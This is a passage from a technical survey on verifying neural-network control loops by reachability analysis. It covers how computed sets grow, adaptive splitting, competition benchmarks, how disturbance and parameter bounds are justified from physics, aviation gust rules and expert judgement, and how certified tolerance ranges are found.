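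The threshold depends strongly on how fast the loop contracts. If L rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the threshold falls by three quarters, from 0.005 to 0.00125. This is a reason to look for a contraction certificate, or at least a controller that makes the loop contract quickly, before using more computing time on the sets.

In this model, splitting the initial set can also keep the radius bounded. With w = 0.004, the radius settles at 0.055 if it starts below 0.145 and grows without limit if it starts above. An initial set of radius 0.2 is therefore too large, but the radius stays bounded if the set is split into two halves of radius 0.1. When w is above its threshold, splitting the initial set only delays the failure, because the radius grows without limit even from a single point. The tool would have to keep splitting during the run so that the quadratic error always depends on the size of a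 small piece.

An experiment could find this threshold for a real loop by gradually increasing the disturbance until the sets became too large to use. None of the neural network experiments described so far does this, and Revol's table varies the number of steps but not the size of the disturbance.

### Splitting boxes where they grow

*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* splits during the run. Its theorem is the continuous-time counterpart of the formula for r_k. In simplified notation, the distance from any true run to the limits of the box at time t is at most

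e^{ct} r₀ + (ℓ_u ε + ℓ_w w)(e^{ct} − 1)/c.

Here e is the base of the natural logarithm, c is the expansion rate of the embedding system, ε is the error of the bounds on the network, and ℓ_u and ℓ_w measure how strongly the command and the disturbance act on the plant. The printed theorem also puts ℓ_u in front of the disturbance, but the proof gives ℓ_w. The theorem assumes continuous feedback, although the algorithm also works with a command held constant between samples.

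The rate c describes the growth of the box, which can expand even when the set of states inside it does not. For the turning square, c is 1, although the square stays the same size. The paper also gives an easier bound on c, obtained by adding ℓ_u times the network's Lipschitz bound to the expansion rate of the plant without its controller. This bound is never lower than the uncontrolled plant's rate, so it cannot show that a controller stabilises an unstable plant.

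In every control period, the algorithm treats each box as follows:

1. Bound the network on the box with CROWN, unless the box is a small piece that can reuse the bounds of the larger box it came from.
2. Follow the box for a fraction of the period, a tenth in the vehicle experiment, and extrapolate its width to the end.
3. If the estimate exceeds a chosen width, go back to the start of the period and cut the box in half along every axis. Repeat the procedure for each piece until the pieces are narrow enough or reach a depth limit.
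4. Otherwise follow the box to the end of the period.

Running CROWN takes most of the time, so small pieces that reuse the larger box's bounds add little time. But they reduce only the part of the error that comes from r₀, and the network error ε stays the same as for the larger box.

On a double integrator over five steps, the finer of two settings gave the following results.

| Method | Time in seconds | Area of the final set |
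|---|---|---|
| contraction-guided splitting | 0.83 | 0.0075 |
| same box method, initial set split evenly | 1.47 | 0.0090 |
| Reach-LP, initial set split evenly | 3.15 | 0.0100 |
| Reach-LP, splitting guided by simulation | 2.16 | 0.0880 |
| ReachLipBnB, which uses Lipschitz bounds | 3.68 | 0.0120 |

The paper's main claim, 33 per cent better accuracy in a quarter of the time, comes from a comparison with evenly split Reach-LP, whose set is a third larger. The paper's method produces a set with 17 per cent less area, in 43 per cent less time, than the same box method without adaptive splitting. The second comparison is a fairer measure of how much choosing where and when to split helps.

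On a vehicle model with four state variables, allowing one more level of pieces to run CROWN afresh reduced the final volume from 1.69 to 0.79 and increased the time from 1.6 to 3.3 seconds. Even the smaller final box, reached after five control periods, has about 49,000 times the volume of the initial set, or about 15 times the length per side on average. The paper plots 200 true runs but does not give the volume they fill, so readers cannot tell from these numbers how much of the growth is real.

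Neither experiment contains a disturbance, and both stop after five control periods, so they do not show how well the method controls the term with w, which splitting cannot reduce directly. Halving every axis also produces 2ⁿ pieces for n state variables, which is 16 for the vehicle and 4,096 for a quadrotor with twelve variables.

### Three competition benchmarks without a disturbance

Sets can grow too large even when the plant is exactly known, as in the spacecraft docking benchmark of the 2026 competition. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time" there, although the simulated runs look stable. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only with the range of initial velocities halved, from ±0.28 to ±0.14 metres per second.

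The network is the most plausible reason that the computed set grows too large in this benchmark. It has two layers of 256 tanh neurons, and the tool has to enclose it again in each of 40 control periods. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty to its nonlinear requirement, which ties the permitted speed to the distance from the other spacecraft. That may explain why a final check fails, but it is unlikely to explain the set's growth, since the requirement normally plays no part in computing the set. The plant is also an unlikely cause because it is linear and, without thrust, the initial velocities would move the spacecraft by only about 11 metres along each axis in 40 seconds, while the initial positions already span 36 metres.

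CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, has a control period of only 0.02 seconds. The cart's position starts within ±0.1 and must lie within ±0.001 from second 8 to second 10. A proof therefore has to follow the loop for 500 control periods and show that the set becomes a hundred times narrower. By the growth formula, if each period shrank the set by two per cent, w and e together could add at most about 0.00002 per period, and a disturbance would use up part of that amount. CORA proved the requirement in 227 seconds after reducing the initial range of every variable to 40 per cent, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the initial volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail because the control steps are so frequent.

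For the quadrotor, JuliaReach can handle pieces of the initial set with a hundredth of the full radius. Six variables have an initial range, so covering the full set with such pieces would take 100⁶, or a trillion, runs. At about ten seconds each, these would take more than 300,000 years on one machine. CROWN-Reach needed only 1,024 pieces, so a moderate gain in precision per piece greatly reduces the number of runs.

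No tool is the most precise on every benchmark. On the double pendulum with the less robust of its two controllers, CORA returned "unknown", while JuliaReach found a proof with 72 pieces in 14 minutes and CROWN-Reach found one with 225 pieces in 67 seconds. Sets that grow too large in one tool are therefore weak evidence about the closed loop, and trying a second tool is often the easiest next step.

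### Several steps at once

A tool can avoid some intermediate boxes by treating several steps as one function. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes two options, applying one-step bounds T times or bounding a chain of T copies of the loop once, and notes that they trade computing time against tightness. For the square that turns by 45 degrees, two steps combined turn it by 90 degrees, so the upright box fits exactly. In Revol's filter, ten is the smallest number of combined steps that keeps the interval widths bounded.

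Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, apply this idea to nonlinear plants with neural network controllers. They encode the plant and the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each step has its own disturbance variable, so the result holds even if the disturbance varies freely from step to step. The program grows with every step it includes, so in the experiments they join at most ten forward steps at a time.

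Combining forward and backward analysis also reduces the number of steps each has to cover. Forward analysis covers the first steps from the initial set. Backward analysis computes a set of states from which the loop reaches the goal in the remaining steps under every allowed disturbance. If the forward set lies inside the backward set at the step where the two meet, the loop reaches its goal. For a proof that the loop avoids an unsafe region, the backward set must instead contain every state from which some disturbance could lead there.

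Backward sets can also grow too large. For a rotating rigid body with six state variables, an older method enclosed five backward steps in a set with a volume of 373,000. The new method reduced the volume to 25,700 on its first pass and to 125 after repeated passes, each using the previous result as its starting region.

For the unicycle, forward analysis alone took between 19 and 49 minutes for 50 steps, depending on network size. The combined strategy proved both parts of the requirement in 9 to 13 minutes, with 47 forward steps and 3 backward ones. It was slower than forward analysis alone on the other two benchmarks, taking about twice as long for the rigid body, between three and four and a half hours for ten steps. These results support using the combined strategy for long runs, where a few difficult steps at the end take most of the time.

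### The price of splitting a disturbance

If the range of a constant parameter is divided into N cells, N runs are enough, regardless of their length. A freely varying disturbance can be in a different cell at every step, so tracking every case separately takes up to N^k runs for k steps. With four cells and the pendulum's twenty control periods, a constant parameter takes 4 runs and a freely varying disturbance takes up to about 10¹².

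The number of runs falls sharply when the unknown parameter can change only rarely. If the mass changes at most once, and only at a sampling time, there are 4 runs without a change and 19 · 4 · 3 = 228 runs with one, or 232 in total.

A tool can limit the number of computations to N·k by joining the sets from all cells after each step. This does not make the sets tighter for an additive disturbance, because adding W to a set is already exact and the join restores all of W. It can help when the disturbance multiplies the state or the command, since the tool then bounds each product over a smaller range. But every join removes the link between the disturbance and the state it has caused.

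Changing the controller may be more effective. The competition's navigation benchmark has two networks of the same size for the same robot, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
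| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |

The plant, initial set and requirement are the same in both columns, so the improvement comes entirely from the network. CORA became about 180 times faster. This model also has no disturbance, but a controller that keeps the computed sets small leaves more room for a disturbance.

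## How are the bounds chosen and justified?

A proof covers only the values in the set W or P that the analyst entered, so a set that is too small leaves out values that can occur on the machine. If the set is too large, the requirement may be false for some value in it, and then no tool can prove the requirement.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, for example, may be required to stop within 50 metres. Under full braking on a road with friction coefficient μ, its stopping distance is v²/(2μg). This is about 25 metres on dry asphalt, where people commonly quote a μ of about 0.8, and about 200 metres on ice, where μ is around 0.1. A proof for μ between 0.7 and 0.9 does not cover rain. The range from 0.1 to 0.9 covers most weather, but the car cannot stop in time for any μ below 0.41. The widest range a proof can cover therefore starts at about 0.41, and somebody has to keep the car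 off roads with less grip.

An analyst who shrinks the bounds on disturbances and plant parameters until the tool returns "verified" has found a range of conditions that the control loop can withstand. The proof provides no evidence that the real system stays within that range.

### Physical limits and data sheets

The most reliable bounds come from physics or from how the plant is built. A motor cannot deliver more torque than its current limiter allows, a tank holds between zero and its full volume, and friction never pushes a moving part forward. These limits hold at every moment, so they are valid even for an unknown that varies arbitrarily over time, but they are often too wide to be useful.

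Data sheets give narrower ranges, but a tolerance usually applies to a new part at a stated temperature, so it does not cover wear or heat. A "typical" value is not a limit. Tolerances also combine, so if the pendulum's mass is known to within 10 per cent and its length to within 2 per cent, the torque factor 1/(mL²) can be 13 per cent below its nominal value or 16 per cent above it.

Measuring the individual machine often gives better bounds than its data sheet. For example, if a drone is weighed before take-off, the uncertainty in its mass can be set by the error of the scales instead of the manufacturer's range.

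### Gusts and turbulence in engineering standards

For wind, engineers have written standards, though mostly for purposes other than control. The most detailed is the US rule on the structure of transport aeroplanes, 14 CFR 25.341. The text in force on 11 August 2026, in eCFR's *Gust and turbulence loads*, requires designers to calculate the loads from single gusts. The gusts have the shape

U(s) = (U_ds/2)(1 − cos(πs/H)) for 0 ≤ s ≤ 2H,

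where s is the distance flown into the gust, H the distance at which it peaks and U_ds its peak speed. H lies between 30 and 350 feet (9 to 107 metres), and the designer has to search this range for the worst case of each load. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) prints the formula for the peak, with H in feet:

U_ds = U_ref · F_g · (H/350)^(1/6).

F_g is a factor of at most 1 that depends on the aeroplane. The reference speed U_ref is 56 feet per second (17 m/s) at sea level, 44 feet per second at 15,000 feet and 20.86 feet per second at 60,000 feet.

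These are equivalent airspeeds, the speeds that would produce the same pressure in air of sea-level density. At 60,000 feet, where the air is thin, an equivalent gust of 20.86 feet per second is a true gust of about 68 feet per second. An analyst who enters 20.86 as the wind velocity makes the disturbance set less than a third as wide as it should be.

The 2014 text stops at 50,000 feet with 26 feet per second, and AIN's *Part 25 Rule Harmonizes Certification to EASA Standards* (2014) gives 9 February 2015 as the effective date of an update. The present figures lie on the same straight line, extended by 10,000 feet, so the choice of edition makes less difference here than it might.

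In reachability analysis, such a gust is almost a parameter, because its shape is fixed and only H, the direction and the starting time are unknown. A proof for every wind signal up to 17 m/s would cover it, but might fail because of reversing winds that the rule does not include. The family of single gusts may also be too small. Peckham objects in *A Summary of Atmospheric Turbulence Recorded by NATO Aircraft* that gusts occur continuously while an aircraft flies in turbulent air. The rule covers continuous turbulence separately, with an intensity of 90 feet per second at sea level. That number multiplies a ratio of root-mean-square values, so it is not a limit on wind speed.

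Other rules have lower figures. 14 CFR 29.341, copied in CustomsMobile's *Gust loads*, requires large helicopters to withstand gusts of 30 feet per second (9.1 m/s), even in hover. *Discrete Gust Model for Launch Vehicle Assessments* (Leahy, 2008) reports that NASA used a gust of 9 m/s with a wavelength of 60 to 300 metres for Apollo and the Space Shuttle. None of these documents is about small drones flying between buildings.

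The US military specification for flying qualities describes turbulence as a random process. According to Moorhouse and Heffley's *The Status of Military Specifications with Regard to Atmospheric Turbulence*, the 1980 edition, MIL-F-8785C, retains two mathematical forms, Dryden and von Kármán. It defines three turbulence intensities by their probability of occurring, which is one in ten for the first and one in a thousand for the second. Near the ground, the Dryden model depends on the wind speed at 20 feet. *Aerospace Blockset*, a help page for simulation software, gives this speed as 15 knots for light turbulence, 30 for moderate and 45 for severe. The standard deviation of the vertical gusts is a tenth of that speed, or about 1.5 m/s for moderate turbulence.

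The specification is meant to give pilots a realistic task in a simulator. Its 90-degree change of wind direction over a certain height comes from the wind conditions during an actual accident, which makes it a plausible severe case but not an upper limit. Moorhouse and Heffley write that a standard needs only a model good enough for the judgement at hand.

The current edition is difficult to check. EverySpec's *MIL STD 1700 1799* lists MIL-STD-1797B, whose distribution is controlled, as the successor to MIL-STD-1797A, and *NASA's Flying Qualities Research Contributions to MIL-STD-1797C* mentions a planned update. Researchers without access have to take their turbulence figures from older public texts.

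The current standard for wind turbines, the fourth edition of IEC 61400-1 (IEC's *Wind energy generation systems*, 2019, with *Amendment 1*, 2025), separates normal from extreme wind conditions and has a further chapter on assessing the actual site. An analyst of a neural network controller could use the same division, proving accurate tracking for a normal set of disturbances and only the absence of collisions for an extreme set. Even the extreme conditions can be exceeded, since a site has a one-in-three chance of exceeding its 50-year gust at least once in 20 years.

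A printed limit can also be ambiguous. IEC (2025) issued an official interpretation to clarify that an upper temperature of 40 °C requires turbines of the standard classes to operate and generate power at that temperature, but not to reach full rated power.

### From wind speed to acceleration

*MIL-HDBK-310* (2016), a US handbook of climatic data, warns that its figures are not design criteria. Designers have to derive those from the way the particular item responds to its environment. For a drone, the analyst has to turn a wind speed into a force and then into an acceleration. The drag force is

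F = ½ρAv²,

where ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³ at sea level), v the speed of the air relative to the drone and A the drag area, which includes the drag coefficient. A drone with A = 0.02 m² that hovers in a wind of 10 m/s experiences

F = 0.5 · 1.225 · 0.02 · 100 ≈ 1.2 N.

If the drone's mass is 1.4 kg, the wind accelerates it at about 0.9 m/s². The table converts three of the standards' figures for the same drone.

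| Wind | Speed | Force | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| helicopter gust | 9.1 m/s | 1.0 N | 0.7 m/s² |
| worked example | 10 m/s | 1.2 N | 0.9 m/s² |
| aeroplane gust at sea level | 17 m/s | 3.6 N | 2.5 m/s² |
| "severe" wind at 20 feet | 23 m/s | 6.6 N | 4.7 m/s² |

The conversion leaves out the wind's effect on rotor thrust and any torque on the body, so a complete bound would be larger. It also assumes the drone is hovering. If the drone flies at 5 m/s into the 10 m/s wind, the air passes it at 15 m/s. Even if the model already includes the drag from the drone's own motion, the wind adds 2.5 N, twice as much as in hover. The bound therefore depends on the speeds that the tool is supposed to compute, as it did for the pendulum's friction.

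The disturbance also varies over time as the wind does. A steady wind of 8 m/s with gusts of 2 m/s either way produces accelerations between 0.3 and 0.9 m/s². The analyst can model this as a constant 0.6 m/s² plus a part that varies freely within ±0.28 m/s². That range is about a third as wide as the range for a disturbance that varies freely within ±0.9 m/s².

### Cutting off a Gaussian

The Dryden model produces gusts by filtering Gaussian noise, and a Gaussian variable has no largest value. No bounded set contains all its values, so analysts commonly cut it off at three standard deviations. A single value lies outside that range with a probability of 0.27 per cent, which sounds negligible. Over 50 independent steps, however, the chance of leaving the set at least once is

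1 − 0.9973⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13.

The proof does not cover these 13 per cent of runs, though they may still be safe. If the Gaussian model is right, the analyst can therefore claim that at least 87 per cent of runs are safe. With independent noise on three axes, the chance of leaving the set rises to a third. Cutting off at four standard deviations instead lowers the chance for one axis to 0.3 per cent, but makes the set a third wider.

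Successive gusts are correlated, which makes the figure for a Gaussian model lower than this calculation gives. But large gusts are more frequent in reality than in a Gaussian distribution, as Moorhouse and Heffley point out, so the true figure could be higher. They add that models with more realistic large gusts make simulator sessions vary more from run to run, which is undesirable for testing pilots. This reason for using a Gaussian model does not apply to a proof.

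### Asking experts

If there is neither a data sheet nor a standard, the analyst can ask people who know the machine, but people's ranges tend to be too narrow. When psychologists ask for ranges that should contain the true value 98 per cent of the time, far more than 2 per cent of the ranges miss it. In some early experiments, about 40 per cent did.

The chance that at least one range misses its parameter's true value grows with the number of parameters. Suppose an expert gives a 98 per cent range for each of the drone's eight uncertain parameters, and the errors are independent. If each range has a 98 per cent chance of containing the true value, as the expert believes, the probability that all eight do is 85 per cent. If each range misses 40 per cent of the time, that probability is below 2 per cent.

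Structured elicitation is meant to reduce this overconfidence. A facilitator questions the experts separately before they discuss anything, and asks for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best estimate, because people who start from a best estimate tend to stay close to it. The facilitator may then ask them to imagine a measurement outside their range and explain how it could have happened. In Roger Cooke's method, the experts also answer test questions whose answers the facilitator knows, and those who judge their own uncertainty well get more weight.

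These methods improve the ranges, but the ranges still hold only with high probability. Using them as W or P assumes that they always hold, much as the three-sigma cut does.

### Combinations that cannot occur

Giving each uncertain parameter its own range produces a box that contains every combination of their values, including physically impossible ones. Suppose that the 1.4 kg drone has a moment of inertia J of 0.010 kg m² about its pitch axis, and that it can carry a compact payload of up to 0.5 kg rigidly mounted 0.2 metres below its centre of mass. Its total mass m then lies between 1.4 and 1.9 kg, and J lies between 0.010 and 0.0247 kg m². One corner of this box combines the mass of a fully loaded drone with the inertia of an empty one. A drone with those values would turn two and a half times as readily as the real loaded drone, and a proof could fail because the controller overshoots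 in this impossible case.

The payload p determines both quantities:

m = 1.4 + p
J = 0.010 + 0.04 · 1.4p/(1.4 + p).

If the analyst makes p the unknown, the box shrinks to a curve. A zonotope cannot store the curve exactly but can enclose it closely:

m = 1.65 + 0.25α
J = 0.01795 + 0.00737α + 0.0006β,

with α and β between −1 and 1. The shared factor α links a high mass to a high inertia. This set contains every real combination and covers only 8 per cent of the box's area.

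Some links between parameters are inequalities. None of a rigid body's three principal moments of inertia can exceed the sum of the other two, and a flat quadrotor is close to this limit. If its moments are 0.010, 0.010 and 0.019, a tolerance of 10 per cent on each allows the combination 0.009, 0.009 and 0.0209, which no rigid body can have. Adding the constraint J_z ≤ J_x + J_y removes such combinations from the box.

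A constraint that links uncertain parameters needs its own justification. The inequality between the moments of inertia holds for every rigid body, but the formula for the payload is wrong if an operator mounts the load anywhere other than the assumed position.

### The reasons that verification papers give

Papers on neural network control rarely explain where their bounds come from. Everett and colleagues give no reason for the bound of 0.005 in their quadrotor experiment. If the bound is an acceleration in m/s², as the printed equation suggests, it corresponds to a wind of about 0.8 m/s on the 1.4 kg drone, which is barely enough to make smoke drift.

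Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, avoid the question in one of their examples and depend on it in the other. The first is an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, with commands of −1, 0 or 1 and a disturbance of at most w added to the command. They increase w until the proof fails, which happens above 0.25. No source for w is necessary, because the limit is the result. (In simulation, random disturbances made no difference at any level, so a test of that kind would not have revealed a limit at all.)

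Julian and Kochenderfer's other example is a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. For four of the eight advisories that restrict the climb rate, they assume that the pilot accelerates at between g/4 and g/3, but they cite no pilot data to support this range. If the pilot may accelerate at up to g/2, the reachable set overlaps the collision region, so safety is no longer guaranteed. Julian and Kochenderfer write that safety-critical systems need firm bounds on the uncertainty.

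Round numbers are common elsewhere too. Zhang and Xu vary their springs and dampers by 5 per cent, Wang and colleagues vary their spacecraft's thrust by the same amount, Junnarkar and colleagues vary motor torque by 25 per cent, and the competition's unicycle has an error of 0.0001. These look like test settings rather than measurements. That is reasonable in a paper that compares algorithms, since every method is tested on the same set, but it becomes a problem when a reader takes "verified" as a statement about a real spacecraft or car. The ranges used in domain randomization are no better evidence, because research groups seem to copy them from one another.

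### The bound in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reachability proof supports one claim in it, and the bound appears next to that claim as an assumption. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing such arguments, has a separate symbol for assumptions, so that a reviewer can see what the claim depends on. For the drone, the record might look like this:

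| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | the hovering drone stays at least 1 metre from the walls |
| Disturbance set | horizontal acceleration of up to 0.9 m/s² in any direction |
| Behaviour over time | free to change at any moment |
| Basis | wind up to 10 m/s, drag area 0.02 m², mass at least 1.4 kg |
| Evidence | wind-tunnel test of the drag, weighing before each flight |
| Limit on use | no take-off if the forecast includes gusts above 8 m/s |
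| Check in flight | compare the measured acceleration with the model's |
| If the check fails | land |

The limit on use lets an operator enforce part of the assumption. The margin between 8 and 10 m/s allows for forecast errors, and it also needs evidence. The in-flight check can detect a violation only after it has begun, so the landing procedure has to work outside the proved set.

Flight records cannot prove that an assumed disturbance bound will always hold, although they can show that it is too small. After 50 comparable flights, the next one has a 1 in 51 chance of a larger disturbance than any so far, so the largest recorded value is not a guaranteed bound.

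The record should include the basis for the bound as well as the final number, because the machine may change. If somebody adds a light antenna that raises the drag area to 0.03 m², the same wind accelerates the drone at 1.3 m/s², and the proof no longer applies.

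## How large a disturbance or parameter range has been certified?

An assurance case needs a disturbance set that is both realistic and small enough for a tool to prove the requirement. The certified range is the largest disturbance or parameter set for which a tool has proved the requirement. To find it, an analyst picks a basic set, such as external torques of up to 0.01, multiplies it by a factor s and runs the tool. Bisection keeps the number of runs low. The analyst starts with one s at which the proof succeeded and a larger one at which it failed, tests the value halfway between, and repeats this on the half where the result changes. Ten runs narrow the interval containing the limit to about a thousandth of its starting width.

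A proof at some s is a lower bound on the loop's true tolerance, the largest s for which the requirement holds. An "unknown" result gives no upper bound, which would require finding a permitted run that breaks the requirement.

The pendulum shows how far apart the two bounds can be. Suppose the torque is T = −θ − 0.5v under continuous feedback, V is the earlier function 11θ² + 2θv + v², and the mass m lies within 0.5(1 ± s). V decreases in every state for all these masses as long as 4/m stays between about 5.44 and 110. Bisection on s between 0 and 1 succeeds at 0.469, fails at 0.484 and ends near 0.47, which allows a mass of up to 0.735. The pendulum actually falls over only if the mass exceeds 2. For any constant mass below 2, its energy, with the controller's torque counted as a spring, can be used to prove that it returns to upright. The gap between 0.735 and 2 exists because of this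 choice of V and because V also covers masses that change during the run.

A certified range is meaningful only when stated with the requirement, the initial set, the time horizon and the assumption about how the unknown behaves over time. It also depends on the shape of the basic set, because scaling mass and friction together finds the limit for only one fixed proportion between them. Bisection can miss larger certifiable ranges. Although the true requirement can only get harder to meet as the scale factor s grows, a tool may fail at one value and succeed at a larger one, for example because the larger set triggers finer splitting. A few values above the first failure are therefore worth trying, since a proof at any of them also covers all smaller sets.

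Researchers already run searches of this kind, but they usually scale something other than the uncertainty. Competition teams shrink the initial set, as CORA's team did to verify CartPole with initial ranges at 40 per cent of their original size. Junnarkar and colleagues fix the uncertainty and bisect on ρ, the level that determines the size of the certified region V ≤ ρ. Harapanahalli and colleagues enlarged their quadrotor's region during training in steps of a hundredth, taking the next step whenever the loss reached zero. They stopped at the size they had planned, so that region is not a measured limit either.

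### The mountain car and the pilot

Julian and Kochenderfer did scale the disturbance, in 2019. Their underpowered car, which has to rock its way out of a valley, has a position p and a velocity v that change at each step according to

p ← p + v
v ← v + 0.0015(u + δ) − 0.0025 cos(3p),

where the command u is −1, 0 or 1 and the disturbance δ is at most w in size. The controller has five hidden layers of 30 ReLU neurons and imitates a solution computed for a car with δ equal to −0.5, 0 or 0.5, each with probability one third.

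The proof goes as follows:

1. Cut the whole state space into cells, 341,523 in the final version.
2. Use a network verifier to find which of the three commands can occur in each cell.
3. For each cell and possible command, enclose all next states under every allowed δ in a polygon, and mark every cell that the polygon touches.
4. Start with all cells marked and repeat the third step. If only states at the goal remain, the car reaches the goal from every starting state.

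The second step took 73 seconds with the verifier ReluVal and 16 hours with the older Reluplex. Testing 100 random points per cell instead missed one command in one cell, so a proof based on sampling would have had a gap. Following the sets over time took only a few seconds. The commands in a cell do not depend on w, so the analyst can reuse them for each new disturbance level and search for the limit with little computation.

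The cells also make the proof less precise. If a cell's polygon touches that cell, the cell stays marked permanently, even if the real car always leaves it. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore kept dividing such cells. They needed the smallest ones at low speeds, at the bottom of the valley and around p = 0.4, where the engine is only just stronger than gravity. A larger w makes every polygon taller, so some polygons may again touch their own cells, even where the car could previously be shown to leave.

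The proof succeeds up to w = 0.25, a quarter of full control. Since the command never exceeds 1 in size, this also covers any engine that delivers between 75 and 125 per cent of the commanded force. In simulations from 10,000 random starting points, with a disturbance that always opposed the command, the car reached the goal for every w below 0.5. The true tolerance therefore seems to lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Constant opposition is plausibly the worst case, but this has not been proven, so the tolerance could be below 0.5.

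The collision-avoidance example is much larger, with nine networks, 3.65 million cells and 175 processor-hours of network verification. The analysis starts 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and covers every initial altitude difference and climb rate in the model. The aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. The proof holds for pilot accelerations from g/4 to g/3, but when the upper limit is raised to g/2, the computed set overlaps the collision zone.

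However, an overlap does not prove that a collision can happen. Julian and Kochenderfer report no run in which a pilot accelerating at g/2 hits the other aircraft, so the system may tolerate g/2 or more even though the proof fails there. They also give no results between g/3 and g/2, where a few more runs could have narrowed down where the proof begins to fail.

### What the competition leaves fixed

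The most widely used benchmarks do not measure how large a disturbance or parameter range a controller can tolerate. Of the twelve problems that Sasaki and colleagues describe for the 2026 competition, only the unicycle has an explicit plant disturbance. All the physical coefficients are fixed, including the quadrotor's mass of 1.4 kg, the friction of the CartPole hinge and the air drag on the cars.

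The competition's version of the collision-avoidance system replaces the pilot's interval from g/4 to g/3 with a choice of three values. The participating tools use a fixed rule instead of this choice, so the pilot adds no uncertainty. The violations they find do not contradict the 2019 proof, because the competition's requirement is stricter. The competition requires 100 feet of vertical separation at each of the first ten seconds, when the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

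Sasaki and colleagues kept the benchmarks unchanged from 2025 so the community can track progress, and the verified, falsified and unknown results are essentially the same in both years. They suggest larger networks, richer plant dynamics and harder requirements for the future. New tools use the same problems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a verifier based on branch and bound, which splits a set until the bounds on every piece suffice. It too describes the quadrotor, docking and navigation tasks by their initial sets and requirements.

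Adding an uncertain mass would need some care. In the quadrotor benchmark, the vertical acceleration contains the terms

g cos(x₈) cos(x₇) − g − u₁/m.

In level flight the two gravity terms cancel, so u₁ is the thrust beyond what a 1.4 kg drone needs to hover. If an analyst replaces m with an interval, the hovering thrust in the model still matches the drone's weight exactly, whatever that weight is. A real drone that is 5 per cent heavier than its controller assumes would accelerate downward at 0.47 m/s². Unless the controller reacts, it would fall 6 centimetres in half a second, enough to take it from the middle of the permitted altitude band to the edge. The correct model keeps the nominal mass in the hovering thrust and uses the uncertain mass everywhere else.

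### Ranges certified in 2025 and 2026

Certificates have produced most of the recent results with real uncertainty. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, consider plants of the form

x' = f(x, u) + G·d(t, x), with |d(t, x)| ≤ ε(x),

where the matrix G specifies which equations the disturbance enters. The bound ε may depend on the state, which suits errors such as unknown friction that grow with speed. At each state, the worst disturbance pushes in the direction in which V increases fastest, so

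V' ≤ (∂V/∂x) f(x, u) + |(∂V/∂x) G| ε(x).

Wei and colleagues train one network for V and another for the controller until the right-hand side is negative throughout a region except in a small ball around the resting point. They then check this inequality rigorously with branch and bound. They also limit the networks' Lipschitz constants, which bounds the second and third derivatives of V and lets the check cover larger boxes at once. If the check succeeds, every run that starts inside the certified level set of V stays there and ends up close to the resting point.

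This inequality also gives an alternative to bisection. Once V and the controller are fixed, the largest constant ε can be found by comparing the inequality's two terms at every state. For the pendulum with the torque T = −θ − 0.5v and masses within 10 per cent of nominal, if the outside torque is at most 0.17, V cannot rise above 15.7, its highest value on the benchmark's initial set, and the angle never exceeds 1.25 radians. A steady torque of 1 holds the heaviest pendulum at 1.26 radians, so the largest outside torque that keeps the angle within 1.25 radians lies between 0.17 and 1.

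The table lists ranges from recent papers on neural network controllers. Except for the unicycle, the guarantee has no time limit.

| Source | Plant | Network | Uncertain quantity | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junnarkar and colleagues | pendulum, 2 states | recurrent, 2 internal states | outside torque up to 10% of the motor's limit | α,β-CROWN |
| Junnarkar and colleagues | pendulum, 2 states | recurrent, 2 internal states | delivered torque within 25% of the command | α,β-CROWN |
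| Zhang and Xu | four carts, 8 states | two hidden layers | spring and damping constants ±5% | matrix inequality |
| Wang and colleagues | docking spacecraft | two hidden layers of 256 | thrust ±5% | matrix inequality |
| Wei and colleagues | planar quadrotor, 6 states | Lipschitz-bounded | horizontal wind term up to 0.003 | branch and bound |
| Sasaki and colleagues | unicycle, 4 states | one hidden layer of 500 | acceleration error up to 0.0001 | set computation, 10 s |

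The percentages do not rank the results, because the spacecraft result bounds how strongly an added thrust disturbance can separate two runs, while the other certificates prove that the state stays in a region. The researchers also appear to have chosen the ranges in advance and then proved them, so the tools might be able to certify larger ones. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues do calculate a largest tolerable plant error, but their printed matrices do not agree with the result.

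None of these results covers a quadrotor with an uncertain mass or a road vehicle with uncertain tyre friction, which are two of the most obvious practical cases. The closest results are for the pendulum. Zhang and Xu allow its length to vary by 2 per cent, and the 25 per cent torque error is equivalent to a range of masses if there is no friction.

The quadrotor's wind term is very small. If it is an acceleration in m/s², it is about 1/300 of the 0.9 m/s² that a 10 m/s wind causes on the 1.4 kg drone considered earlier. It would then correspond to a wind of about 0.6 m/s, similar to the disturbance in Everett and colleagues' quadrotor test.

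Some larger quadrotor results do not certify a disturbance range. Harapanahalli and colleagues' contraction region covers ten state variables but no disturbance. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains a controller for a quadrotor under changing outside forces. In simulation, the controller brought the quadrotor back to its resting point from all of a million randomly chosen starting states. The paper fairly calls this strong empirical support, but it is not a proof for the states in between. The controller also receives the current force as an input, so the result is little evidence of how a drone that cannot measure the wind would perform.

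### Searching for small deviations that cause a failure

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, approach the limit from the other side. They collect the plant parameters in a list δ, with δ₀ for the nominal values, and define a controller's tolerance as the largest set of δ for which every run meets the requirement. Computing that set is intractable for a controller and a simulator that they treat as black boxes, so they look for the violation closest to δ₀:

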